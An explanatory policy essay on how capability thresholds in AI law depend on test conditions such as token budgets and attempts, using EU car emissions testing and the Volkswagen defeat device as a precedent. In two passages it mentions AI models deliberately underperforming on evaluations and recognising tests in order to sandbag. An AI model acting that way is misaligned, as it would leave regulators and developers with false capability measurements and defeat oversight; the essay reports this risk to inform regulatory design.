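# Specifying test conditions for AI rules that depend on measured capability: lessons from vehicle emissions testing

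## What it means for a rule to depend on measured capability

Some rules for artificial intelligence place duties on a developer only when a model is capable enough to be dangerous. The developer may then have to report to a regulator, tighten its security or hold the model back from release. To apply such a rule, somebody has to measure what the model can do, usually by giving it a set of tasks and counting how many it completes. The count depends on both the model and the tester, who decides how much computation the model may use, what software and tools it runs with, and how many tries it gets.

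*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's test score can depend on whether it makes one long attempt at each question or several shorter ones. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave six language models from Anthropic and OpenAI 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many academic fields. Each model could read and write up to five million tokens (word fragments) per question. When the models used the whole allowance on one long attempt, they solved 42% of the questions on average. The researchers calculated that the average rose to 61% when the same allowance was split over ten shorter attempts and a question counted as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The gap is much narrower on some other benchmarks (standard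 sets of test tasks).

Suppose a law imposes duties on any model scoring 50% or more on these questions. If a model performs exactly like this average, a tester who allows one attempt will find that the law doesn't cover it, and a tester who allows ten will find that it does, though both have tested the same model correctly. The score is a function s(m, c) of the model m and the test conditions c, but a clause that reads "s(m) ≥ 50%" omits c. If the model's scores under the various permissible conditions fall on both sides of the threshold, whoever chooses the conditions decides whether the law applies. The 50% has no definite meaning until the clause fixes c. McFadyen and colleagues make the same point from an engineering perspective. They want the budget, the feedback and the rules for submitting answers treated as "part of the measurement definition".

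### Terms

*Elicitation* is the technical work of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools, extra computation or fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). For example, a tester might invite the model to try a different approach after each answer. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary text that developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its glossary defines "model elicitation" as "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", so that an evaluator can accurately measure the full range of these "that can likely be attained". Propensities are a model's tendencies, and affordances are what its surroundings let it do, such as use a web browser.

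The last phrase of that definition is important, but it leaves open who does the attaining and at what expense. The Code partly answers this elsewhere. As the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it, the Code ties elicitation to the abilities of likely misusers and to the model's expected use.

A *scaffold* is the software around a model that lets it act in steps, call tools and keep notes. A language model on its own only produces text, but a scaffold can run a program the model has written and return any error message so the model can fix the program. A *token budget* is the amount of text, in tokens, that a model may read and write in one attempt at a task. Published tests on Humanity's Last Exam typically allow 64,000 tokens, whereas McFadyen and colleagues allowed five million.

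The *elicitation conditions* of a test are the full description of how the tester ran it: model version, scaffold, tools, effort, feedback and number of attempts. Changing any of these conditions produces a different measurement. For one entry in the Institute's study, the conditions were roughly as follows: Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, in a general-purpose scaffold, with a command line and Python, ten million tokens per attempt, no feedback on whether an answer is right, and five attempts per task.

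*Under-elicitation* occurs when a test result is lower than what the model can achieve in the hands of the users the rule is concerned with. Suppose a tester stops a model after 64,000 tokens on a hacking task, but a criminal group would pay for five million. If the model fails within the tester's limit but would succeed with the larger amount, the tester has under-elicited it. Because the definition depends on the users, the same test can under-elicit a model with respect to a state intelligence service and be adequate with respect to a teenager. A *capability trigger* is a provision whose duties begin when a model's measured capability reaches a stated level, like the imaginary 50% clause above.

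### What present rules trigger on

Most lawmakers have so far avoided the problem by using quantities that are easier to measure. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. It also classes companies with gross revenues above $500 million as "large frontier developers", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* reports that New York's RAISE Act combines the same two figures. An earlier version of the New York bill instead used a threshold of $100 million in annual spending on computation, but amendments brought it into line with California's law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. A regulator can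 find all of these quantities in accounts and training logs without testing the model.

The EU's stated approach is different. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". The Act places heavier duties on models "with systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Code of Practice lists help with weapons of mass destruction, large cyber-attacks, loss of human control and mass manipulation as such risks. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text of the classification rule, gives two ways for a model to enter this class.

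Under Article 51(1)(a), a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators are to assess with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact after considering the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. As reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the size or quality of the training data, the training computation and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Under Article 51(2), the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

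Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if its capabilities equal or surpass those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Because this standard is relative, test conditions affect both sides of the comparison. If the leading model was tested with a large token budget and a newcomer with a small one, the newcomer can fall short even if it is just as capable. Article 51 does not specify token budgets, scaffolds or the number of attempts, leaving all three to be settled by what counts as "appropriate".

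Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, tried to make the definition usable. They wrote it as outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and it is not Commission policy. Their method gives a model a combined score

C = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

where each b is the model's result on one benchmark and each w is a weight. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the combinations of scores which account for most of the differences between models. A model has high-impact capabilities if C passes a threshold derived from a reference model, for which the report uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration. Their worked example takes four benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, and more than 30 models.

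The formula specifies how to add up the scores but not how to obtain them. Every score b in it depends on elicitation conditions, just as the single score did in the opening example. Hobbhahn and colleagues recognize this and say that if developers are to assess their own models, the authority should supply a detailed description of how to run each benchmark.

Of the frontier-AI laws in force in the EU, California and New York, only the EU's AI Act is triggered directly by a measured capability, under Article 51(1)(a). However, the only number in Article 51 is a threshold for training computation. The Commission may add benchmarks through secondary legislation, but according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed the review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 and ranked systemic-risk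 criteria lower.

The compute threshold is becoming a less accurate proxy for the capability in the legal definition. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, said they had assumed that the systemic-risk duties would reach only about 5 to 15 companies. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The case for measuring capability itself grows stronger as more models pass 10²⁵ FLOP without being near the frontier.

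The classification can now also lead to enforcement. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

Capability thresholds are much more common in the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The developer works out how a model could cause harm, designs proxies for the harmful tasks, and tries to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer takes a predetermined action, such as withholding release until it has dealt with the risk.

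These frameworks are starting to gain legal backing. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that none of its models has reached, and must leave safety margins that allow for under-elicitation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In the United States, KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* compares the Californian and New York laws with a newer one from Illinois and lists a written safety framework as the core requirement. A measured capability can therefore have legal consequences even where no statute contains a capability trigger. In these cases, the company chooses the threshold and largely chooses the elicitation conditions.

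### Two ways to get the answer wrong

A test that is too weak lets a dangerous model avoid the safeguards. In the earlier example, the model scores 42% with one attempt and 61% with ten. Suppose the lawmaker fears a well-funded group that can make ten attempts and check the results. A single-attempt test puts the model under the 50% line, so it is sold without the safeguards even though the group can reach 61% with it.

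An unrealistically strong test burdens the developer and customers of a harmless model. The 61% figure counts a question as solved if any one of ten attempts is right, but a user with ten different answers to a hard question and no answer key may not know which to believe. If real users could get only 45% out of the model, the developer pays for safeguards that protect nobody, and customers wait for a safe product. In their main results, McFadyen and colleagues credit a model with its best answer within an attempt. When they counted only its first or last answer, which is arguably closer to real use, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. In a small pilot, a second language model that picked the best of several answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so the overstatement may not last.

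When testers put in more effort, they miss fewer dangerous models but raise more false alarms. A drafter can only partly compensate by pairing a demanding test with a higher threshold, because some models gain more than others from extra effort. McFadyen and colleagues found that the lead of newer models usually grows at large budgets, so the test conditions affect which models exceed the threshold as well as how many.

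The two errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. A high score proves that the model did the tasks, at least under the test conditions. A low score may mean that the model cannot do them or that it ran out of tokens, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. A developer that tests its own model also bears the harm from a false alarm, while most of the harm from a miss falls on strangers. Such tests can therefore come out too weak without any cheating, if nobody has a reason to keep trying for a higher score.

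### Declaring the assumption

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that when a developer claims a model is safe because it failed the test tasks, the claim rests on assumptions that usually go unstated. They name three for an existing model: that the evaluators have thought of all the relevant routes to harm, that a model which fails the proxy task would also fail the real one, and that the evaluators have adequately elicited the model's capabilities. If the third assumption is false, the evaluators will believe that the model cannot do something it can do. Forecasts about future models require several more assumptions.

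According to Barnett and Thiergart, whether anyone can justify the assumption depends on the danger in question. It may be possible for misuse by people, because evaluators only have to get more out of the model than misusers would. The developer can arrange this by giving evaluators more access than the public, such as a version without safety training and the right to fine-tune it, while ordinary users have only monitored access. For harm that a model might cause by acting on its own, there is no human user to outdo, so evaluators would have to get close to the model's "true limit". They could fail because they don't know of better methods or because the model deliberately underperforms. Barnett and Thiergart think it is unclear how anyone could currently justify the assumption in that case.

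They propose that regulation require developers to publish a list of their assumptions with a justification for each, except where publication would help an attacker, and to have outside experts review it. If the list is missing or the justifications are inadequate, development should stop, as it should when tests reveal danger. Evaluations whose assumptions nobody can justify are still informative, so developers should run them but not offer the results as evidence of safety.

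Barnett and Thiergart's diagnosis has held up well. The Institute's 2026 results show the failure they described, with the customary budgets leaving a good deal of capability unmeasured on several benchmarks. Their remedy is harder to accept in full. They acknowledge that developers cannot yet justify many of the assumptions, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to halt a lot of frontier development immediately. A regulator who applied it less strictly would need a standard for "adequate", which the paper doesn't supply.

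Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, draws on their paper to propose a milder scheme, in which a public taxonomy would reveal developers' choices, such as when to stop testing, without dictating them. Under either proposal, two developers could declare different conditions for the same test and get different legal results for equally capable models. Disclosure lets a regulator see when this has happened, but the rule itself has to fix the conditions to prevent it.

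Car emissions rules are a useful precedent because they also made a legal duty depend on a measurement, and carmakers could exploit the test conditions. Regulators had specified those conditions in detail, but the results still differed from what cars emitted on the road.

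## How laboratory emissions tests drifted from the road

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the EU, it needs *type approval*, an official certificate that the model meets the rules. The exhaust figures for that certificate came from a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which the EU began to phase out in 2017. Every model's figures had to stay below limits for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides (NOx), and in 2009 the EU adopted binding targets for the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of new cars. Many member states also based their vehicle taxes on the official CO2 figure.

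### How the test worked

*Explaining road transport emissions* (2016), a guide from the European Environment Agency, describes the laboratory procedure. The tester took one production car to represent the whole type and put it on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A trained driver followed a *test cycle*, a fixed schedule of speeds, while sealed bags collected the exhaust. The laboratory then analysed the gas to calculate the grams of each pollutant emitted per kilometre.

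The NEDC test cycle lasted 1,180 seconds and covered 10.9 km, at an average of 33 km/h and a top speed of 120 km/h. The first version, from 1970, represented driving in busy European cities, and an update in 1990 added a faster part. The accelerations were gentle because cars were lighter and less powerful when engineers designed the cycle, and the car stood still for more than a fifth of the time. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), the study that later led regulators to Volkswagen, compared the cycle with real driving using "relative positive acceleration", a measure of how hard and how often a car speeds up. The NEDC scored 0.15 m/s² and the main American test cycle 0.23, while five real routes in California scored between 0.24 and 0.33.

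Rollers have no wind and no road surface, so the laboratory had to set their resistance to match the car's. The figures came from a separate "coast-down" test on an outdoor track. The driver took the car up to about 120 km/h, put it in neutral and let it roll while instruments recorded its speed. At each speed v, the resisting force is the car's mass times its rate of slowing. Engineers fitted a curve to these forces,

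F(v) = f₀ + f₁v + f₂v²

and set the rollers to reproduce it. The constant f₀ mostly reflects the tyres and f₂ the air. If the three coefficients are too low, the engine has an easier job throughout the laboratory test, however exactly the driver follows the schedule. Outsiders could not easily check them. According to the ICCT's *Official vs. real-world road load in EU vehicle testing* (2016), a fact sheet from the International Council on Clean Transportation, the coefficients went into approval documents that were closed to the public.

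### The lawful allowances

The procedure left many small choices to the manufacturer, even though it looked strict. The table below lists the main ones. Most of the entries come from the EEA. TNO (2012), the Dutch organisation for applied research, adds battery charging and wheel alignment. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Zacharof and colleagues, 2015) adds the use of pre-series parts. The last two rows come from the UN/ECE's *Regulation No 101* (2012), the legal text on measuring CO2.

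| Allowance | What the rules left open | How it lowered the result |
|---|---|---|
| Test car | Equipment classed as a dealer-fitted extra did not count towards its weight, and it could contain pre-series parts | A lighter car needs less energy |
| Tyres and wheels | The maker chose the "standard" set, and half the tread could be gone | Narrow, worn tyres roll more easily |
| Tyre pressure | Testers set the pressure on "cold" tyres, but no rule said how cold | Harder tyres roll more easily |
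| Brakes and alignment | The maker could adjust both before testing | Less drag on the wheels |
| Battery | The maker could charge it before the test | The engine did not have to recharge it |
| Temperature | "Normal running temperature" had no definition on the track, and the laboratory had a permitted range | Warm parts have less friction |
| Resistance settings | The track could be very smooth, or the maker could use standard table values instead of measuring | Lower resistance on the rollers, especially for vans and other bulky vehicles |
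| Driving | The driver could stray 2 km/h from the schedule and sometimes use higher gears | Smoother, slower driving |
| Instruments | Each had a tolerance | The laboratory could calibrate towards the favourable end |
| Declared value | The maker's own CO2 figure stood if the measured one was no more than 4% higher | An official figure up to 4% too low |
| Rounding | Results went to the nearest whole gram | Under half a gram |

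The 4% margin allowed a car that emitted 104 g/km of CO2 in the test to have an official value of 100. If the result exceeded the maker's figure by more than 4%, the maker could test the same car again, and the measured average replaced the maker's figure only after a third test. Rounding hardly mattered, since half a gram is only 0.4% of 130 g/km.

For most of the other allowances, published estimates cover groups rather than single items. From tests for the European Commission, reported by the EEA, TNO estimated that using every coast-down allowance lowers measured CO2 by about 4.5%. The 2015 study by Tietge and colleagues gives these allowances a larger role, attributing about a quarter of the 2014 gap between official and real CO2 emissions to the resistance settings they affect. It attributes more than half of the gap to allowances on the rollers, such as battery charge, instrument tolerances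 and driving technique. About a tenth came from technologies that save more fuel in the test than on the road, such as systems that switch the engine off at a standstill, since the car stands still for so much of the test cycle. Another tenth came from air conditioning and other equipment that was switched off during the test. These shares are based on published studies and discussions with testing experts, so they are better guides to the order of importance than to exact amounts.

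TNO (2016) made a more direct measurement by independently putting cars through the official NEDC procedure. On the rollers alone, its engineers measured 20 g/km more CO2 than the official values, about a sixth of a typical official figure at the time. Differences in resistance settings and test weight added to that gap. Traffic, weather and driving habits cannot explain it, because both results came from the same laboratory test. Both testers had followed the rules and got different results, just as two testers of an AI model can when one allows more attempts.

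### Measuring the gap

The ICCT, a research organisation, began comparing official CO2 values with real-world ones in 2012. Its first report used fuel logs for 28,000 cars, which their owners had entered on a German website, Spritmonitor.de. It found that the gap had grown from 7% for cars built in 2001 to 21% for those built in 2010. The ICCT then made the comparison a regular series, with partners including TNO. The sixth update, *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), used data on about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight countries. The sources included fuel cards for company cars, consumer websites, a German household survey, and road tests by magazines and motoring clubs.

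The calculation is simple. Nearly all the carbon in fuel becomes CO2, so fuel use serves as a measure of emissions. A Spritmonitor user fills the tank and then records each later refill and the distance driven. Dividing total fuel by total distance gives the real consumption R, and comparing it with the official value O gives the gap:

gap = (R − O) / O

The researchers combined the sources by averaging private cars and company cars separately, weighting each source by its number of cars. They then gave the two averages equal weight because each group makes up about half of the new-car market.

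According to the 2015 update, the combined gap grew from 8% in 2001 to 40% in 2014. Over the same period, the official average for new cars fell 28%, from 170 to 123 g/km. Applying the gap to those averages suggests that emissions on the road fell only about 6%, from roughly 184 to 172 g/km. Tietge and colleagues found the gap almost unchanged in 2017, at 39%. By then it was costing the buyer of a new car about €400 a year in unexpected fuel.

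The Spritmonitor results match those from the German household survey, which aims to represent the population, even though people who log their own fuel use may not be typical drivers. The gap also depends on who is driving and how. In 2017 it was 42% for company cars, whose drivers have less reason to save fuel, and 36% for private ones. When the Spanish website km77.com changed its road test in 2016, chiefly by cutting the top speed from 170 to 120 km/h, the gap shrank by 18 percentage points for the 20 cars it tested both ways. A single figure such as 39% therefore depends partly on the researchers' choices, but all the sources show the upward trend to 2015.

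### Why the growth matters more than the gap

An unrealistic test can still be useful. If every car emitted 20% more on the road than in the laboratory, year after year, a regulator could multiply the results by 1.2 and set the limit accordingly, and buyers could still rank cars correctly. The NEDC was unrealistic from the start. Because regulators last amended it in the 1990s, its lack of realism can explain a steady gap but not one that grew fivefold. The cars, the way manufacturers tested them or the way people drove must have changed.

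Driving habits don't explain why the gap between official and on-road emissions grew. Spritmonitor asks users to describe their driving style, and the 2015 update found that the gap had grown among economical, balanced and fast drivers alike. By 2014, even the economical drivers' cars emitted 29% more than their official values. Touring Club Schweiz, a Swiss motoring club, offers a better controlled comparison, though it tests only about 20 cars a year. It has run road tests since 1996 and reports that the driver and driving behaviour have stayed the same, yet the gap in its tests rose by about 35 percentage points in two decades.

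A small part of the growth in the percentage gap between official and real-world emissions came from the fall in official emissions. As they fall, the same difference in grams becomes a larger percentage. Tietge and colleagues calculated that if the difference had stayed at its 2001 level of 15 g/km, the gap among Spritmonitor users would have risen from 8% to 12% by 2014, but it actually rose to 37%.

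The ICCT (2013) found that the gap grew especially fast after 2007–2008, when several countries switched to CO2-based car taxes and the EU introduced its mandatory targets. It also tended to jump when a manufacturer released a redesigned model, which gave the manufacturer a new chance to prepare the car for the test. Together with TNO's repeat tests, this timing is strong evidence that much of the improvement in official figures came from manufacturers fitting cars and test preparations to the procedure. Some of the improvement came from engineering that saved a little fuel on the road but much more in the laboratory test.

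NOx from diesel cars shows a similar pattern. As the limits became stricter, NEDC results became a worse guide to emissions under more realistic conditions. The EEA compares the NEDC with laboratory cycles that researchers built from records of real European driving. Diesel cars built to the EU's first emission standard in the early 1990s emitted up to 40% more on the realistic cycles than on the NEDC. Those built to the sixth standard, from 2014, emitted almost five times as much.

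In answers to a European Parliament inquiry, the EEA (2016) said that specialists had understood the general reasons for the discrepancies between laboratory and road results "from early on". But the UK's Committee on Climate Change (2015), an official advisory body, noted that manufacturers carried out most of the testing and that nobody officially re-checked the results in real-world conditions. A company that reported realistic values would have been at a disadvantage to its competitors.

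The gap between laboratory and road results stopped growing after 2015, but Tietge and colleagues could not separate the effects of several possible causes. Manufacturers had already met the 2015 target and were under less pressure, they may have run out of allowances to use, and buyers were turning away from diesel, which had the larger gap. The Volkswagen emissions scandal had also increased public scrutiny.

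### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

European researchers had found diesel cars emitting four to seven times the legal NOx limit on the road. The ICCT wanted to know how diesels performed in the United States, where the limits were tighter. Its first contact with West Virginia University was in November 2012, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The university proposed a study costing about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

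Thompson and colleagues tested three diesel cars, two from the 2012 model year and one from 2013. They rented two and got the third from a private owner, so no manufacturer had prepared them. All three were certified to a NOx limit of 0.07 grams per mile (about 0.043 g/km). The team checked the cars for fault codes, installed portable measuring equipment and drove them on five routes: a Los Angeles motorway, the city centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road outside Los Angeles. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle.

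The first car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the second 5 to 20 times. The third stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the limit. On the long trip, the second car averaged six times the limit, although it complied on flat stretches with the cruise control at 120 km/h.

The first two cars also went to the certification laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, where they passed the standard American cycle with emissions at about half and just over a third of the limit. The team compared the portable equipment with the laboratory's instruments to check that measurement error did not explain the gap between the road and laboratory results. Cold engines couldn't explain it either, because the road tests began with warm engines, which usually emit less NOx than engines started cold, as in the laboratory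 cycle. An unrealistic cycle was also an unlikely explanation, because both cars were far over the limit on the Los Angeles city route, which followed, with small changes, the streets that engineers had used to develop the American test.

In their report, the researchers accused no one of cheating, named no manufacturer, and limited their conclusions to the three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens. The team found the discrepancy by running the same cars under different conditions, without access to the software that controlled the engines. Official checks would probably have missed it, because American regulators also used rollers to test passenger cars after sale.

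After the study came out in May 2014, CARB continued the investigation (Thiruvengadam, 2019). According to the later notice of violation from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Volkswagen spent about a year blaming technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It recalled cars in December 2014, but CARB's follow-up tests found only a small improvement. CARB then widened its tests, and none of the company's explanations accounted for the results. Volkswagen admitted what it had done only when it became clear that the regulators would not certify its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation.

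The EPA issued the notice in September 2015. The two regulators had found that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx on the road. According to the EEA, the software monitored speed, engine operation, air pressure and surrounding conditions such as temperature to recognise a test in progress, and then ran the emissions controls properly. On the road it reduced them or switched them off. Under American law, such a feature is a *defeat device*. The EPA's allegations covered roughly 482,000 cars sold in the United States since 2008, and Volkswagen soon said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In November 2015 the EPA sent a second notice, about larger diesel models.

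### Two failures that need different remedies

The growth in the CO2 gap and the Volkswagen fraud both involved cars that did better in the laboratory than on the road, but they were very different in law. The ICCT stressed in 2013 that nothing in its analysis of the CO2 gap suggested manufacturers had done anything illegal. They had used choices that the test procedure allowed. Volkswagen's software changed how the car behaved when it detected a test, which American rules prohibited.

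The size of a discrepancy doesn't show which of the two has happened. European diesels from many makers emitted several times the NOx limit on the road, and the third car in the West Virginia study emitted ten times the limit on a mountain road while complying elsewhere. Investigators can tell the two apart by changing one thing at a time. If an independent laboratory repeats the official test on an ordinary car, a result that depended on special preparation gets worse, as TNO's did by 20 g/km. Volkswagen's cars passed that check because CARB's laboratory recreated the conditions that the software checked for, and only a test that the software did not detect could expose it.

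A regulator can counter lawful exploitation of the test procedure by specifying the tyre temperature, narrowing the tolerances, using a more realistic cycle and having someone other than the manufacturer choose and prepare the car. It can also track how cars perform on the road, so that it notices early if the gap between road and test results is growing. Prosecution would achieve little here, since nobody has broken a rule. To counter test detection, the regulator needs a ban with penalties, the right to inspect software and some tests whose conditions the manufacturer cannot predict.

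A capability trigger can have both problems. A developer may choose a small token budget or a basic scaffold because the rule permits it, and a model may recognise an evaluation and deliberately underperform, which is one form of *sandbagging*. Specifying the elicitation conditions in detail would stop developers from choosing weak ones, but it could also make the test easier for a model to recognise, because the test would run the same way every time. A drafter therefore needs a fixed test, so that results are comparable, and a varied test to check those results against. The EU combined the two in this way for cars when it kept a laboratory test and added one on the road.

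## What the real-driving test specified and what it fixed

The EU's on-road test took its central idea from a dispute over American trucks. In October 1998 the US government announced settlements with seven makers of heavy diesel engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo. According to the EPA, the companies had sold 1.3 million engines that passed the official test but had software that turned off their emissions controls on the highway, where they emitted up to three times as much NOx. The government also accused two of the makers, Mack and Renault, of not adequately disclosing the software, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1998).

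The makers agreed to pay $83.4 million in penalties and to spend more than $1 billion in all, according to the EPA's *Cummins Engine Company Diesel Engine Clean Air Act Settlement*. Because they settled, no court decided whether the software was illegal. Detroit Diesel denied the violations in its agreement with the EPA.

Before the settlements, a truck engine had to meet its limit on one laboratory schedule of speeds and loads. The settlements also added a *not-to-exceed zone*. On a chart of engine speed against torque (turning force), the old test traces a single path. The zone covers a large area of the chart, roughly everything above low speed and 30% of full torque and power. In the version the EPA later wrote into its general rules, average emissions over any period of 30 seconds or more inside the zone had to stay below a ceiling, typically 1.25 times the ordinary limit.

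If E(c) is what the engine emits under conditions c, the old rule was

E(c₀) ≤ L

for one published schedule c₀ and limit L. The new rule was

E(c) ≤ k × L for every c in the zone Z

where k is a tolerance such as 1.25. A maker gains little by tuning the engine to one path through the zone, because a tester can pick another. However, an engine that is idling or crawling through a city at low load is outside the zone, and the ceiling doesn't apply to it.

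### A range of trips instead of a schedule

EU legislation from 2007 had already suggested portable measuring equipment and not-to-exceed limits for cars. In January 2011 the European Commission set up a working group to design a test around them, according to *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016). In the resulting *real-driving emissions test*, equipment on board measures a car's exhaust on public roads within stated limits on route, weather and driving style.

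DieselNet's technical reference *EU* dates the vote on the first part of the real-driving test to May 2015, four months before the EPA accused Volkswagen, so the scandal didn't create the test. From April 2016, manufacturers only had to measure and report emissions. A binding NOx limit followed in September 2017 for newly approved models.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1154* (2017), the approval authority proposes a trip, and the manufacturer has to show that the car, load and driving are representative of the group of models under test. Engineers then attach the portable equipment, which weighs about 30 kg in its newer versions. It samples the exhaust while someone drives the car in ordinary traffic, and a satellite receiver tracks the route.

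A trip counts only if it falls within the ranges below, which are from the Euro 6d stage that took full effect in 2020. Most come from TransportPolicy.net's *EU*. The cap on climbing comes from *Real Driving Emissions*, a guide by AECC, an association of companies that make exhaust-cleaning equipment.

| Condition | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Duration | 90 to 120 minutes |
| Distance | More than 16 km each of urban, rural and motorway driving |
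| Share of distance | Urban 29–44%, rural 23–43%, motorway 23–43% |
| Average speed | Urban 15–40 km/h, rural 60–90 km/h, motorway above 90 km/h with at least five minutes above 100 km/h |
| Temperature | 0 to 30 °C, or −7 to 35 °C in the "extended" range |
| Altitude | Up to 700 m, or 1,300 m in the extended range |
| Climbing | No more than 1,200 m of ascent per 100 km |
| Load | Up to 90% of the maximum |

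In the extended ranges the test is more lenient: the evaluator divides the emissions from that part of the trip by 1.6.

A driver could stay within all these ranges and still drive unusually gently or harshly, so the rules include two checks on driving style. The check for harshness multiplies the car's speed by its acceleration at each moment when it is speeding up, which gives the power per kilogram going into acceleration. The evaluator takes the 95th percentile, the value that only the hardest 5% of these moments exceed, and rejects the trip if it is above a ceiling. The check for gentleness uses relative positive acceleration, on which the NEDC had scored so low, and the evaluator rejects the trip if the figure is below a floor. Both checks apply separately to the urban, rural and motorway parts, so calm motorway driving can't offset harsh city driving.

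Another check uses CO2 as a sign of how hard the engine worked. Software divides the trip into overlapping windows and compares the CO2 per kilometre in each with the car's laboratory result. Enough windows must fall within a set margin of the laboratory result.

The rules leave open the streets, the time of day, the traffic, the wind and the exact sequence of stops. The NEDC set the required speed at every second, but an engineer preparing for the road test knows only the permitted ranges of conditions, so the safest approach is to build emissions controls that work throughout them. However, two valid trips in the same car will give different NOx figures, which makes the test a poor basis for ranking similar cars or setting a tax. It works better for enforcing a limit, because a car then only needs to stay below the limit on each trip.

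To get the final result, the evaluator calculates

M = m × RF

where m is the measured NOx per kilometre and RF is a correction factor. RF is 1 on most trips. If the car emitted over 20–30% more CO2 per kilometre than in the laboratory, RF falls below 1, because the trip demanded unusually hard work from the engine. M has to stay under the ceiling for the whole trip and also for the urban part alone, where exhaust reaches the most people.

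Before 2018 the rules offered two methods for evaluating a drive. One averaged the data over windows of "normal" driving, and the other sorted the data by power at the wheels and reweighted them. The same drive could therefore have two official results. The fourth and last part of the original rules replaced both methods with the simpler formula above.

### How far over the limit a car may go

The legal NOx limit for a Euro 6 diesel car is 80 milligrams per kilometre. On the road, the car may emit up to this limit multiplied by a *conformity factor*. The table shows the diesel limit multiplied by each factor DieselNet lists. The ICCT's *Euro 6e* (2022) also reports the factor's change from 1.43 to 1.10.

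| Stage | Factor | NOx allowed on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary stage, new models from September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| Original plan for January 2020 | 1.5 | 120 mg/km |
| Factor that took effect instead | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| Euro 6e, new models from September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 mg/km |

The Commission gave two reasons for allowing more than 80. Portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory, so a car that emits 80 may get a reading of 95. The original plan added 0.5 to the factor for this error. The temporary factor added another 0.6 to give manufacturers time to adapt.

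The second reason is easy to defend if the extra allowance has an end date, as this one did. The first reason, instrument error, is weaker than it looks, because error can lower a reading as well as raise it, but the allowance only helps the manufacturer. A company that measures its own cars accurately could design them to emit 100 mg/km and expect to pass most tests at a ceiling of 120. The Joint Research Centre later reviewed the equipment and concluded that a margin of 0.32 would be enough in 2020 and 0.23 in 2021. By Euro 6e the margin had fallen to 0.10, a fifth of the original. Better instruments account for some of this, but the early margin now looks generous. A margin on an AI capability threshold would also need regular review.

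Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors, and in December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had exceeded its powers. The Commission had set the factors in a technical regulation, but the court held that changing the limit in this way required ordinary legislation. It did not decide whether the factors were technically necessary.

The Commission responded in June 2019 with a bill to put the same factors into law. Parliament wanted them to end by 30 September 2022, after which cars would pass or fail on their raw readings. The Council, which represents the member states, thought the equipment was too inaccurate for that, and by April 2021 the two were deadlocked.

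Germany, Hungary and the Commission had meanwhile appealed, and in January 2022 the Court of Justice overturned the judgment, as reported in Agence Europe's *Court rules inadmissible action of three European capitals against EU law*. The court found that the regulation did not directly concern the cities, so they had no right to bring the case. The factors stayed in force, but the court never decided whether the Commission had been entitled to set them. A drafter can avoid this uncertainty by stating in the law itself who may set the tolerance and how large it may be.

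### What happened to diesel NOx

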